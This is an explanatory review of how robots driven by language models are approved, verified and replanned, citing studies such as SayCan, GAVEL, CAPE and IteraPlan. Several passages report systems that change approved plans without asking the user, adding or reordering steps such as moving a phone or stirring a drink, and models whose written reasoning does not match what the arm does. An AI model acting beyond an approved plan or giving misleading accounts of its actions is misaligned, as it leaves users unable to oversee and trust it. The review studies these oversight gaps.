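1. The software converts the program into an automaton, which is a diagram of the program's possible states and the events that lead from one to another.
2. It builds a model of the world with one state for every combination of true and false observations. With *n* observations there are 2ⁿ states, so the pedestrian example has two and the backpack example has four. Any state can follow any other.
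3. It combines the two and searches for a sequence that breaks the rule.

The proof assumes that any state can follow any other, so it covers a pedestrian who steps out at the worst possible moment, even if that is very unlikely. A sound approval requires this "demonic" assumption. Successful test drives, however many, would not justify the proof's conclusion.

The proof applies only to the model, though, which leaves out much of what makes driving dangerous. The model assumes that the robot detects pedestrians correctly. If the camera misses a child behind a parked car, the robot can obey the rule and still hit the child. The model also divides time into steps without specifying how long they last. A robot that travels at 1.5 metres per second and checks for pedestrians twice a second covers 75 centimetres between checks. The rule also permits a move command in the same step that a pedestrian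 appears.

The model also records that the program sends a velocity command but not the speed. Yang and colleagues leave variable assignments out of the automata they show because the rule does not depend on them. A program that took the corner twice as fast would therefore pass the same test. The pedestrian rule does not mention cars, so Yang and colleagues wrote a separate rule for them. A user would have to think of every other hazard and write a rule for it too.

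Verification also requires the complete program. The conversion software can handle only program structures it has rules for, and it cannot analyse code that a language model has not yet written. A proof about the five-line loop would have to assume that `parse_obj` might return any name. Verification should therefore use the expanded program, with code generation switched off. Otherwise, the robot may run code that the proof did not cover.

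Yang and colleagues also prove that a long plan made up of verified programs is safe, provided that the transitions between programs don't break the rule. Their abstract omits the condition about transitions. The result would spare users from verifying every combination of programs, but they would still have to check the transitions.

Verification also helped improve the model that writes the programs. After the model was trained on 100 programs that had passed, nearly all its new driving programs satisfied the rules. This would save an approver from reading many bad programs, but the rules still don't cover hazards that nobody wrote down.

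Most owners of a household robot could not write a rule in formal logic, so some checkers use a language model to translate the instruction into logic and to assess whether the planned actions fit together. This lets more people use the checkers, but it adds a new source of error. If the model mistranslates the instruction, the software checks the plan against the wrong rule. The model's assessment that the steps are coherent is also weaker evidence than a proof.

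### Repairing a plan before anyone approves it

*GAVEL* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) checks plans against a model of a whole building, a graph that records rooms, objects and relations such as "the potato is inside the fridge". A language model writes a plan from nine basic actions, including going to an object, grasping it and opening a container. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can start, and effects, which change the graph. Qin and colleagues cite GAVEL in their survey as an example of checking before execution, along with MaCoPlanner, which takes its rules from industrial manuals.

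The software applies the actions to the graph in order and stops at the first action whose preconditions do not hold. The failure often shows what is missing. If the robot tries to grasp the potato from too far away, the software adds a step to move the robot to the potato. If the fridge is closed, the software adds steps to go to the fridge and open it. It also makes sure that the robot closes containers it has opened and switches off dangerous appliances. The software sends the plan back to the language model only when it cannot repair the plan itself.

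Recent language models still need this help. On 100 simulated instructions that each combined several tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 24.6% of the time alone and 99.2% with GAVEL. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 38.6% to 99.4%. Planning took almost no longer with GAVEL, which suggests that the software made most of the repairs without asking the models again. These rates measure plan success, since Wang and colleagues simulated the actions symbolically and a grasp worked if its preconditions held. They acknowledge that the graph does not capture geometric feasibility. It can record that the robot is near the fridge, but not whether its arm can reach the back of the shelf.

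GAVEL's repairs add steps, so the approver should see the plan after those repairs. Someone who approved the language model's draft might not expect the robot to open the fridge. Reviewing the repaired plan also makes better use of the person's time, because the software has already found the missing steps that a tired reader might overlook.

A person may still catch errors that GAVEL cannot. In a larger test with a smaller language model, 38 of 500 instructions still failed. Only five of those failures were plans that the robot could not have executed, while 21 came from the stage that identifies the relevant objects in the user's request. If that stage picks the wrong objects, the software can verify a valid plan for the wrong task. The user knows what the request meant and has a good chance of noticing the mistake.

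However, GAVEL does not keep the tasks in a fixed order. An instruction may contain up to five tasks, which the robot could do in up to 120 orders. After each task, the software updates its estimate of where the remaining objects are and chooses the order that should require the least travel. It checks that the tasks will not interfere with one another, but it does not ask the user. Reordering during execution shortened the average journey from 79.69 to 78.01 metres, or about 2%. A user who cares about the order, perhaps wanting medicine brought before the dishes are washed, could have it fixed at approval with very little extra travel.

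### Code-writing robots since 2022

The 2022 design writes a main program for each instruction and fills in functions as it goes. Newer systems often write a series of programs for one task. In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 language models in this role. In each turn, the model receives information about the scene and writes a program, which the robot runs to the end. The model then writes the next program using the printed output, any error messages and, in some versions, a written description of what changed in the scene.

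An approver at the start of the task could read only the program for the first turn. SayCan has a similar problem because it chooses one skill at a time, but a program can cover many movements, so the person would have fewer decisions to make. The pause between turns is also a convenient time to ask for approval. Fu and colleagues let a person correct the robot with feedback during this pause, but the feedback is optional and the robot does not wait for permission.

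The programs have also become more detailed. Liang and colleagues' programs could call a function that picked up a named object and moved it. In the harder tests in *CaP-X*, the model has to find the object in the camera image, work out a grasp and calculate how the arm's joints should bend. The approver can inspect choices that a ready-made function would hide, but the code is much longer and takes some knowledge of robotics to understand. Models also succeeded less often as Fu and colleagues removed the ready-made functions. A small set of well-tested functions may therefore make programs easier to read and more likely to work.

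*CodeActionBench* (2026) gives language models a similar degree of control over a simulated two-armed robot. Its 25 tasks include stacking objects, using tools and handing objects from one arm to the other. The model has no prepared skills, but it can call functions one at a time or combine them in a program, and it can revise its approach after the robot touches something. If the model calls functions one at a time, an approver must again judge each step separately.

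Some of the new code is kept for later tasks. Fu and colleagues collected functions from successful programs and had Gemini 3 Pro pick out the ones that recurred, which produced a library of nine functions. An expert could review these functions once so that users would not have to read them in every program. That would work only if the library stayed fixed between reviews, but Fu and colleagues expect such a library to grow as the robot completes more tasks.

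The revisions can also be made in simulation. Qin and colleagues describe two systems, MEMENTO and FAEA, that run a program in a simulator, observe what goes wrong and rewrite it. In MEMENTO's demonstrations, the resulting programs check whether a grasp or placement has worked and try again if it has not. An approver can read those responses to failure in advance, which is impossible when a robot writes a new program after each failure. This helps only if the simulator resembles the real scene and the program gets comparable information in both. In FAEA's tests, the system received the exact state of the objects and the gripper, which a robot in a kitchen would have to estimate from its cameras.

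## Robot experiments: from a correct plan to a correct execution

A plan can pass every check before execution and still fail when the robot carries it out. To measure how often that happens, researchers have to score the plan and its execution separately. Ahn and colleagues did this in 2022 for SayCan, which chooses one skill at a time. They gave the robot 101 instructions, ranging from letting go of a can to throwing away a spilled drink and bringing something to clean with.

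To measure plan success, three people judged whether the skills that SayCan had selected could carry out the instruction, regardless of how well the robot performed them. To measure execution success, three people watched the robot and judged whether it had achieved the task. In both cases, two votes out of three were enough to count as a success. The team ran the tests in a real office kitchen and in a mock copy of it, where the robot's skills had been trained.

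| Instructions | Kitchen | Plan success | Execution success | Correct plans carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 101 | Mock | 84% | 74% | 88% |
| All 101 | Real | 81% | 60% | 74% |
| 15 that need a single skill | Real | 93% | 87% | 93% |
| 15 that spell out the task | Mock | 93% | 87% | 93% |
| 15 that spell out the task | Real | 93% | 47% | 50% |
| 15 long tasks | Real | 73% | 47% | 64% |

The last column, execution success divided by plan success, is the share of correct plans that the robot executed successfully, provided that every successful execution had a correct plan. If the robot sometimes achieved a task with a list that the raters had rejected, the true share is lower. The totals for the real kitchen differ slightly from the rates for the separate groups of instructions, which imply 80 correct plans (79%) and 59 completed tasks (58%). The ratio is 74% either way.

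If a user had approved exactly the plans that the raters judged correct, about one in four would have failed in the real kitchen. The problem was clearest with instructions that spell out the task, such as moving the rice chips to the far counter. SayCan planned 14 of these 15 correctly in each kitchen, but the robot completed 13 tasks in the mock kitchen and seven in the real one. Fifteen instructions is a small sample, but the plan scores did not reflect this difference. In a separate test with 21 drawer tasks, every plan was correct, but the robot completed only a third of the tasks.

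A user could have caught some of the planning errors. On long tasks, most planning errors were plans that ended too early, for example after bringing one of two objects. The execution failures would have been much harder to foresee, because a correct plan doesn't show that the gripper will miss.

### Raters and approvers

The people who judged SayCan's plans worked much as an approver would, deciding whether a list of skills would achieve what the user had asked for. But their votes had no effect on the robot, and they judged the skills SayCan had selected, a list that is complete only when the task is over. The experiment also defined a correct plan as one that most of the judges accepted, so it cannot show how often a person accepts a bad plan. Measuring that would require plans with faults the researchers already knew about.

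The raters were asked only whether a list of steps would achieve the instruction, but an approver also has to decide whether the robot should carry it out. A list can achieve the instruction and still be a bad idea, for instance if it sends the robot through a doorway where a toddler is playing.

Execution success, like the scores for single skills, measures whether the robot achieved the task, not whether it did any harm on the way. The 40% failure rate in the real kitchen is therefore not an accident rate, and accidents may have occurred in the 60% of tasks that succeeded.

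### How small errors add up

Long tasks fail more often partly because each step is another chance to fail. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of completing the task is the product of their success rates, which is how Text2Motion estimates success for a whole list of steps. Ten steps at 95% each give about 60%, and completing 90% of ten-step tasks would require about 99% on each step. Eight steps at 87% each give about 33%, the same rate as in SayCan's drawer tests, so a robot can fail most long tasks even when each of its skills usually works.

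Drawer tasks are long because SayCan's robot has only one arm. To fetch chips from a drawer, it has to take them out, put them on the counter, close the drawer and pick the chips up again. Ahn and colleagues attribute the low execution rate to manipulation skills that failed when the robot ran them in sequence.

An approver who reads such a list may judge each step almost certain to work and overlook that the whole plan has little better than an even chance of success. Multiplying the steps' success rates can underestimate that chance, though, because a robot that notices a missed grasp can try again and because failures often cluster. If poor lighting ruins every step of one task and no step of another, more tasks succeed than we would predict by multiplying the average success rate per step.

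### Steps written for a learned controller

SayCan's controllers carried out a fixed set of named skills, and engineers could test each skill. Many newer robots have no such set. The survey by Qin and colleagues describes vision-language-action models that generate text after receiving an instruction and before acting. One of them, π0.5, generates a description of the next part of the task and uses it to guide its actions. Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5 combines written reasoning with action generation.

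In these designs, almost any phrase can serve as a step. The controller receives the phrase together with camera images, and its training determines how much influence each has. An approver may read "pick up the soup" when the controller has learned to pick up whatever people usually pick up in similar-looking scenes.

In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this mismatch on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They trained a model to write out the whole plan, the steps it had completed and the next step, then to act until it was time to write again. On ten long tasks of a kind it had trained on, its written plans were 100% correct, but it completed 92% of the trials (50 per task). On the task of putting two moka pots on a stove, it completed only 66%. Most failures came from the actions. In one example, the model wrote that it would take the soup, but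 the arm took the cream cheese.

The researchers then added a check between the text and the motion:

1. The model proposes ten action sequences for the step it has just written.
2. A simulator plays each sequence to its end.
3. A second model, GPT-4o, compares the predicted result with the written step.
4. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

With a model trained on more varied data, the check raised average success on the familiar tasks from 89% to 97%. The individual task scores without the check average 91%, however, so the gain may be closer to six points. The check also raised success from 38% to 53% on 13 tasks that combined familiar skills in new ways, and from 25% to 45% when the researchers changed the background and moved the camera.

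The check chose among possible actions for a step without changing the step itself, so these gains are a fairly direct estimate of how much success the robot was losing when it turned written steps into motion. They probably understate the loss, because the robot could choose only from its own ten proposals. In each of the two new tasks that involved milk, it succeeded 4% of the time even with the check.

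The check would be harder to run in a real kitchen. Wu and colleagues predicted outcomes with a simulator that was a copy of the world in which the robot acted. A physical robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital copy, and either could be wrong. GPT-4o also took seven to ten seconds to answer each query and sometimes misjudged whether the gripper was touching an object.

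The check also doesn't ensure that the robot follows the approved plan, because it compares the actions with the step the model has just written, which a person may not have approved. Designers could fix this by storing the approved plan and comparing the predicted result with that plan instead.

### Whether the gripper does what the text describes

In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied individual movements. They tested DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a simulated arm and writes a short passage of reasoning before each run of ten small actions. The tests covered 1,509 episodes with altered textures, altered lighting and distracting objects.

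About 81% of the passages stated an intention to grasp or release something. For each of these, the researchers measured the gap between the robot's fingers before the passage and during the ten actions that followed, and counted any change of more than two millimetres:

- the fingers moved in the stated direction in 9.0% of cases;
- they moved in the opposite direction in 14.9%;
- they did not move detectably in 76.1%.

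When the text called for a release, the fingers closed in 23.7% of cases and opened in 8.7%.

In some of the 76.1% of cases, the robot may still have been following its plan, because ten actions cover only a short movement and the arm may not yet have reached the object that the text says it will grasp. The 14.9% is harder to explain. Some of it may come from the researchers' keyword search, since a passage about picking up a bowl may also mention letting go of it later. Even so, when the fingers moved, they went the wrong way more often than the right way.

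The robot nevertheless completed 78.9% of the episodes. A test that recorded only success would not have revealed the mismatch.

Karnik and colleagues also replaced or deleted the model's reasoning and tested each version on the same 100 episodes. The robot succeeded in 86% of episodes with its own reasoning, 89% with correct reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text. It also succeeded in 91% when they reversed the stated action, for example by changing "grasp" to "release". None of these differences is statistically significant, but the sample is too small to exclude an effect of up to about ten points. Deleting the text changed the gripper command in 18.6% of the edited cases, so the text did influence the motion, but the motion did not change in the direction the text described.

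In these tests, a person who approved the text would have had almost no control over the arm, perhaps partly because the scene often made the task obvious. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports that on ten simulated tasks where only language indicated the goal, correct reasoning restored 47.8 percentage points of the success that the same model had lost to a faulty instruction. An approved step may therefore matter more when the robot could reasonably do several things with the objects in front of it, as is usual in a kitchen.

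In driving, by contrast, changing a model's written reasoning also changed its actions. Karnik and colleagues used a second model to steer the reasoning of Alpamayo 1.5, a vision-language-action model for cars, towards correct descriptions of the road. On 300 difficult simulated drives, its statements about braking rose from 2,701 to 6,066, and the total reduction in speed after such statements rose from 8.4 to 24.0 metres per second. The same method raised the accuracy of DeepThinkVLA's claims about whether the gripper held an object from 69.3% to 90.2%, but the model's success rate barely changed. Designers would therefore have to test each model before relying on its text for approval.

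### Agreement by coincidence

Text and action can also agree without the text influencing the action. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, give an example in which a fallen tree blocks a car's path. The model writes that the next lane is clear and that the markings allow a lane change, and the car changes lanes. They argue that this reasoning is faithful only if it determined the manoeuvre. If the tree is removed, the car should drive straight on.

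Their own evidence comes from the Alpamayo family of driving models. An annotator compared the reasoning of two versions of a model, before and after a further round of reinforcement learning, on 200 examples. The later version often predicted a better path even when its written reasoning was no better or was worse, so something other than the text had improved its driving.

An equivalent test for approval would keep the kitchen the same and change the approved step. Changing "pick up the sponge" to "pick up the towel" should make the arm go to the towel. Trials where the sponge is the only sensible thing to pick up cannot show whether the wording affected what the arm did.

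*Spa-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for physical robots, includes controls of this kind for spatial instructions. In some trials, the robot has to make the same movement without working out where objects are relative to one another. Other trials break the usual pairing between an object and a task. The comparison helps distinguish a robot that misunderstood the layout from one that understood it but failed to carry out the movement.

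### The right step on the wrong object

A controller that follows an instruction closely can still act on the wrong object if the instruction fits more than one. Suppose four identical napkins lie on a table and the plan repeats "pick up the napkin, put it in the bin" four times. The approver finds nothing wrong with the plan, but the software that locates objects receives the same words each time, so it may choose a napkin that the robot has already dealt with, or the clean one beside somebody's plate.

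*Spatially Grounded Long-Horizon Task Planning in the Wild* (Jung, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of error with identical napkins. The researchers, from Korea University, Microsoft Research and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, built GroundedPlanBench to measure how well models match each step of a plan to a location. It contains 1,009 tasks set in 308 photographs of real scenes.

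A model may use only four actions: open, close, grasp and place. For the first three, it draws a box around the object. The box counts as correct if the area it shares with the annotator's box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. For placing, the model marks a point, which must fall within the annotator's target area. A task counts as a success only if every action is correct.

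Some instructions are explicit, and others are as vague as "tidy up the table". Short tasks take one to four actions, and long ones take nine to 26.

| Model | Short, explicit | Long, explicit | Long, vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash, marking places itself | 67.2% | 42.7% | 17.9% |
| GPT-5.2, with a separate model to find the places | 41.8% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, marking places itself | 42.9% | 14.0% | 2.9% |
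| Qwen3-VL-32B, after extra training on robot videos | 58.8% | 25.9% | 12.9% |

The arrangement in the second row is the closest to a readable task plan. One model writes the steps in words, and another finds the objects. Jung and colleagues found that the written steps often described objects ambiguously or repeated themselves, so the second model could not find everything the task needed. More capable models have appeared since these tests, and they may write clearer steps. But if there are four napkins, any model would still have to add a detail to "the napkin", such as "the one nearest the window", to identify one of them.

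The scores are somewhat strict, because a sensible plan that differs from the annotator's can count as a failure. However, the benchmark accepts different orders when order does not matter.

Gemini-3-Flash's errors on long explicit tasks were concentrated in some of the tasks. The model got 75.1% of the individual actions right and completed 42.7% of the tasks. The benchmark scores a grasp and the placement after it as one unit, so a plan with nine actions has at least five units. If errors were independent, a 75.1% success rate on each unit would mean completing at most about 24% of the tasks.

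The extra training made a larger difference on a physical robot arm. Qwen3-VL-32B completed one of ten tasks without it and seven with it. Ten tasks are too few to give a precise success rate, and the researchers do not report separate scores for plans and executions. They extracted the missing locations automatically from about 43,000 examples of robots at work.

Marking objects in camera images could also help the approver. *Gondola* (2025) describes a planner that writes the next step and outlines the target object and the goal location in several camera views before the robot acts. The approver could see that the robot was about to take the napkin beside the plate. But the outlines cover only the next step, and they are drawn on particular images, so they would be out of date as soon as somebody moved the napkins.

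### Force, path and near misses

A box around a glass does not specify where the robot's fingers will touch it or how hard they will squeeze. GroundedPlanBench scores neither, and Karnik and colleagues' finger measurements record direction but not pressure. A robot could therefore crack the glass even if, by these measures, it followed an approved step exactly.

The path between the start and end of a step also receives little attention. In Wu and colleagues' check, GPT-4o receives an image from the start of the episode and images of the predicted final state. An arm that swung past someone's face would pass if it ended up holding the soup. The LIBERO simulator counts a task as complete once the objects have stayed in the right arrangement for a short time. To check the path, researchers would have to record measurements such as the arm's smallest distance from a person, its highest speed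 near that person and the greatest force on each object. They could then compare these with limits that the approver had accepted.

The driving tests come closest to this. Karnik and colleagues counted a close encounter whenever the car came within half a metre of another road user without hitting them. On the 300 difficult drives, steering the car's reasoning reduced collisions from 46 to 32, while close encounters rose from 15 to 18. Collisions fell by 30%, but collisions and close encounters together fell by 18%. The rise in close encounters is small enough to be chance.

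## Robot experiments: replanning after approval

A robot with a correct plan can still drop a sponge, find a cupboard closed or encounter an object missing from its plan. If it stopped every time, many tasks would stay unfinished, so researchers have built robots that change the rest of the plan and continue. This often lets the robot finish the task, but it may then follow steps that nobody approved.

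### Replanning from 2022 to 2024

Inner Monologue, a 2022 design, adds feedback from the scene to the language model's prompt, including whether the last action worked. *CAPE* (Raman, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains that this feedback determines whether the robot repeats a failed action, since a controller that misses once may succeed the next time. Software, not a person, makes that decision. A retry does not help if the step was impossible from the start. *PROGPROMPT* (Singh, Blukis and colleagues, 2022) points out that even with this feedback, language models proposed actions on objects that were not in the scene.

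In ProgPrompt, Singh and colleagues' system, the program includes recovery actions. Before the robot grabs some salmon, the program checks that the robot is close to it. If not, the robot first runs `find('salmon')`. A later check has the robot open the microwave if the door is closed. The robot can add only the recovery actions listed in the program, and it does so without asking anyone. An approver could read all of them in advance, so these changes would not need a second approval.

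On ten simulated household tasks, with GPT-3 as the language model, the robot succeeded on average in 34% of runs with the checks and 28% without them. The results varied by four to eight percentage points between runs, so the checks may have helped by less than six points. A language model also decided whether each condition held, so a check could be wrong. Singh and colleagues left the checks out of their tests on a physical arm because of real-world uncertainty.

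CAPE works out the recovery after the failure. Software compares the conditions that a skill requires with the current state of the scene. If a condition is not met, the software adds an explanation to the prompt, such as "I am not holding cereal", and the language model proposes a corrective step. One correction can require another. In a task to prepare for a run, the robot could not pick up an energy drink because its only hand was holding a cap. The model proposed putting the cap on the door, but the robot was not near the door, so the model had it walk there first. The robot took these extra steps without consulting anyone, and a person who had approved "pick up the energy drink" would have had no reason to expect them.

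In simulated household tasks, human annotators judged 49.63% of CAPE's plans correct, compared with 28.89% of SayCan's. Raman and colleagues also found that a robot could execute nearly all of CAPE's plans, so most of the plans judged incorrect could still run to the end. CAPE's corrections ensure that the robot can take the next step, but that step may not serve the request. SayCan also chooses its steps as it goes, so the comparison does not show how much CAPE gains over a fixed plan.

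In *Interactive Task Planning with Language Models*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2023) studied plan changes requested by the user. Their robot arm made milk tea, and a customer could change the order after the first, second or third step. GPT-4 received the new request, the recipes and a list of the completed steps, and rewrote the rest of the plan. The robot then carried out the new plan without asking the customer to confirm it.

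Across five changed orders, each with three points of interruption, GPT-4 produced all the steps that the new drink required. In two of the 15 cases, it also added an unrequested instruction to stir the drink until the matcha powder had mixed in, although the researchers' matcha was water-soluble. Later changes produced longer plans. Replacing taro with strawberry took three more steps when the customer asked after the first step and five when they asked after the second, presumably because the taro was already in the cup. Li and colleagues did not compare the robot with one that kept to its original plan, which would have made the wrong drink.

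### What happened to approved programs in IteraPlan

*From Vague Instructions to Task Plans* (Mehri Shervedani, Walter and Žefran, 2025) describes IteraPlan, a system that combines approval with replanning. A language model turns a vague remark such as "I feel hungry" into a program. The software displays the program and asks the user whether it looks correct, and the user can request changes until it does. A robot in a simulated house then runs the program.

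If a step fails, the software puts the error message into a new prompt. The language model may then add constraints, reorder steps or choose different skills, and the robot runs the new plan. The user approved the earlier plan, but the software is not designed to ask the user to approve the new one.

Mehri Shervedani and colleagues ran 40 tests with each of three models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Adding up their results gives the following totals:

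| Rewrites allowed during execution | Successful tests out of 120 |
|---|---|
| None | 90 (75%) |
| One | 113 (94%) |
| Two | 116 (97%) |
| Five | 120 (100%) |

The first row shows how a fixed plan performed, which gives a direct baseline for measuring what replanning added. It also suggests how much an approver can miss, because a quarter of the programs failed even though the simulated robot could perform every available skill flawlessly. Some failed because of collisions or limits that the task description had left out.

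The last row understates how much supervision the models needed. Before execution, only 41 of the 120 first drafts were right without feedback from a person. The same models then rewrote the programs that failed, and nobody checked the rewrites. All 120 programs eventually ran successfully, but a program can run without errors even if a rewrite dropped an ingredient the user wanted. Reviewing every rewrite would have required 44 more approvals across the 120 tests.

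Even the original program may have included an action the user did not expect. Mehri Shervedani and colleagues give `SliceObject('Apple', 'Knife')` as an example of a command that a user can understand without knowing how to program. In their list of skills, slicing ends with the robot throwing the knife. In the simulator this is presumably just a way to empty the robot's hand, but a user who approved the command would not have known about it.

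### Replanning in 2025 and 2026

Some recent systems try to keep as much of the existing plan as possible. *Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation* (Vijayakumar, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) presents Robust-TAMP, which handles objects that come into view during a task. In one set of tests, the robot has to put groceries in a cupboard and mugs in a container. After each pick-and-place, the software checks whether any object needs an action that isn't in the rest of the plan.

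The plan needs extra steps when a grocery item is discovered outside the cupboard, but a phone requires them only if it is lying where the robot has to put a mug, in which case the robot moves it. While the language model writes the extra steps, the robot continues with work that doesn't involve the affected objects or places. The software then inserts the new steps and leaves the others in their original order. The goal stays the same, and the system doesn't ask anyone for permission to change the plan.

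Vijayakumar and colleagues report success on 92.1% of simulated tasks, 47.1 percentage points above four comparison designs. Keeping the old steps in order would also help an approver, who could check what was inserted without rereading the whole plan. However, the software still decides on its own whether an object, such as someone's phone, is in the way.

Other systems limit how long the robot keeps trying. *Cybo-Waiter* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that responds to a failure by taking another look, locating the object again, adjusting its movement or inserting a corrective task. Each part of the work has a time limit and a maximum number of retries, after which the planner rewrites what remains. In *DiMuRe* (2026), the planner for last-resort recovery can run only once per task, for up to 32 rounds, and each piece of code it generates can run for up to 45 seconds. Such limits stop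 a robot from trying forever, but they do not restrict which objects it touches, so it can still cause damage before it reaches a limit.

The systems in the survey by Qin and colleagues differ widely in how they replan. When an action fails its check, ActionReasoning 2.0 discards all the remaining actions and generates new ones from the updated scene. WCM revises its next decision if the scene, the instructions or the results differ from those expected, and it can ask the user for clarification. Qin and colleagues recommend planning fewer steps ahead when outcomes are uncertain, which would also shorten the plan to be approved at the start.

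### Five kinds of change

Approval of a plan can reasonably cover some changes to it. A person who approves wiping a window probably does not want the robot to ask again each time its gripper moves two centimetres to the left. The table below orders five kinds of change by how far they depart from the approved plan.

| Change | Example | Could a reasonable approver have accepted it? |
|---|---|---|
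| Retry | The robot reaches for the sponge again. | Yes, a few times, if the first attempt did not alter the scene. |
| New parameter | The robot grips the sponge nearer its edge. | Yes, for small corrections. No, if the robot moves much faster or presses much harder. |
| Substituted object | The robot takes a towel. | Only if the approver would regard the two objects as interchangeable, such as two new sponges from one packet. |
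| Inserted step | The robot opens the cupboard where the sponge is. | Yes, if the plan clearly requires the step and the robot can undo it. Otherwise, no. |
| Changed goal | The robot washes the dishes instead. | No. |

This order ranks changes by their distance from the plan, not by their potential harm. Retrying a failed pour could flood the table, even though a retry departs less from the plan than an added step to close a drawer, which is usually harmless. A robot should therefore retry an action automatically only if it can tell what the first attempt did.

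A single parameter can also matter a great deal. In *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning through LLM Common-Sense Reasoning*, software generated a plan from a video of a person wiping a tray. It misjudged the sponge's height, and the robot pressed on the tray with more than 60 newtons, roughly the weight of a six-kilogram object. After a user explained that the task was to clean a tray with a sponge, the language model reduced the force by correcting the height and making the arm less stiff. Similar adjustments in the opposite direction would have increased the force to a crushing level.

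Substituting a different object is harder to justify. SayCan's run-time scoring allows it, but HINT, a stricter system in Qin and colleagues' survey, locates the same target again when its estimate of the target's location becomes less certain. That is the right default for an approved plan, because a similar-looking object may belong to somebody else.

Inserted steps vary the most. Somebody who approves putting mugs in a closed container would expect the robot to open it. It is less clear that they would expect it to move a phone, since the plan does not mention the phone and its owner may not find it afterwards. Stirring a drink involves only objects in the plan, but it cannot be undone. A designer could let the robot insert a step without asking if the step is necessary, reversible and confined to objects in the plan. This rule would allow the robot to open the container, but not to move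 the phone or stir the drink.

A system can also change who does the work. IteraPlan divides the steps between the robot and a person after the user has approved the program. It normally uses fixed rules for this, but when GPT-4o made the assignments instead, it got 215 of 282 skills right. A user who expected the robot to slice the apple could reasonably object to being assigned that step.

### When the user asks for the change

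A user who requests a new goal has authorised it, but the language model may misunderstand the request. The study with the tray tested how often this happens before execution. Ten participants, four of whom had never programmed a robot, started with a plan that wiped only the top part of the tray. They had to extend the plan to the whole surface by speaking to GPT-4o, and could read each new version as a behaviour tree.

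Participants were satisfied with the result of 17 of their 24 requests (71%), partly satisfied with four and dissatisfied with three. Everyone ended up with a plan that cleaned the tray, after an average of 2.4 requests. Those who received an unsatisfactory version restored the previous one and tried again.

Some mismatches came from the model, which made incoherent changes as well as the partial and unrequested ones described earlier. One came from a participant's request, which did not mention two positions that the sponge had to reach. The new plan left them out, so the participant was only partly satisfied, but the experimenter rated the result as satisfactory because the plan followed the request. An approval step can catch both kinds of mismatch if the user compares the new plan with the goal and not just with the request.

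In a separate test with 20 requests to pour more or less water, GPT-4o made suitable changes 17 times. A request to leave "a little less space in the glass" means pouring more, but the model reduced the tilt of the jug, probably because of the word "less". Both tests used short, simple plans, and the robot stood still while the model revised them.

Changes during execution are harder to handle. In *Context-Aware Language Understanding in Human-Robot Dialogue with LLMs*, Stoyanchev, Farag and colleagues (2026) collected 484 instructions to a simulated household robot. Given ten similar examples, GPT-5-mini was least accurate when an approved plan was already under way. It produced exactly the right actions for 74% of new commands after a completed task, 50% of interruptions to a task that was going well, and 42% of attempts to correct a failure. The last two groups had fewer than 40 instructions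 each, and the scoring counted any difference from the expected actions as an error.

The model did better when it could respond with "continue" instead of writing out the unfinished part of the old plan. Without this option, its accuracy on interruptions was only 24%.

### Stale approval

An approval can become outdated if the scene changes before the robot acts, even if the plan stays the same. Suppose the owner approves a plan to wipe the window and goes to answer the door, and a child then sits down below the window. The robot can follow every approved step and still do something the owner would now refuse. A rule that requires new approval only when the plan changes would not prevent this.

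The risk grows with time. Suppose, for example, that something relevant changes in a kitchen once an hour on average, at random moments. The chance of at least one such change within *t* hours is 1 − e⁻ᵗ, which is about 3% after two minutes and 39% after half an hour. The last steps of a long task therefore rely on the oldest information. A person who approves a plan in the morning for the robot to carry out in the afternoon is mostly relying on a guess about what conditions will be by then.

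Several current systems recheck part of the scene. Qin and colleagues describe "stale grounding", in which a robot remembers an object but its recorded location no longer supports the proposed action. ETA, a system in their survey, requires a new observation after every tool call that changes the scene. Robo-Harness K1 must identify an object again when its stored position is lost or invalid. By contrast, the behaviour trees in the tray study have no conditions that check whether an object is present, so nothing in the approved plan would stop the robot if the sponge were gone.

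In Robust-TAMP, the language model's decision that an object needs no action remains valid only while the object stays in the same area and has the same relation to the remaining plan. Designers could make an approval depend on recorded facts in the same way. For the window, these might include the sponge's location, a clear floor below the glass and the absence of anyone within a metre. Before each step, the software would check these facts and ask for approval again if any was no longer true.

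It is difficult to choose which facts the robot should check after approval. Robust-TAMP ignores an object that is irrelevant to the task unless it blocks a place the robot needs. Under that rule, the robot would ignore a candle lit after approval if it stood beside the robot's path, even if the gripper held a highly flammable towel. The collaborative assembly robot in *From Perception to Symbolic Task Planning* (2026) compares the number and type of parts still to be installed with what it expected. This check can detect that a worker has fitted a part, but not that the worker's hand is still in the machine.

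Designers could also make approvals expire after a fixed time. This is cruder than checking the scene, but it covers some changes the robot cannot recognise.

### Four rules for asking again

Designers who want human approval to last through a task can choose among four rules.

**The user can approve once and allow any replan.** IteraPlan works this way once the program is running. The user reviews the plan once, and the robot finishes as many tasks as its software can manage. However, if the model may rewrite every step, the user has approved only the initial plan and, at most, the goal.

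A robot that **stops on any deviation** runs the approved steps and halts when one fails. This prevents unapproved steps and suits short tasks that a person can easily restart. It does not protect against stale approval, and stopping may be dangerous, for example when the robot is holding a pan of hot oil. The approved plan would have to include a safe way to stop from every step.

The system that Stoyanchev and colleagues used to collect their instructions seeks the user's approval again for every change to the plan. In one exchange, the robot was carrying an egg to the counter when the user told it to take the egg to a pot. The software displayed the new plan and asked, "Is this right?" The plan wrongly began with picking up the egg again, so the user removed that step. If an action fails, the robot stops and asks for help.

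Users corrected about 20% of the plans the system generated, so asking for their approval was worthwhile. But a later check found that they had sometimes missed mistakes in plans written during a task, even though they were four of the paper's co-authors, who had trained on the system beforehand and knew what errors to expect. Re-approval depends on reviewers' attention.

The person approves limits along with the plan, and the robot asks for re-approval only when a change falls outside them. For the window, the owner might allow three retries, the use of either of two sponges and the opening of one cupboard, but nothing else.

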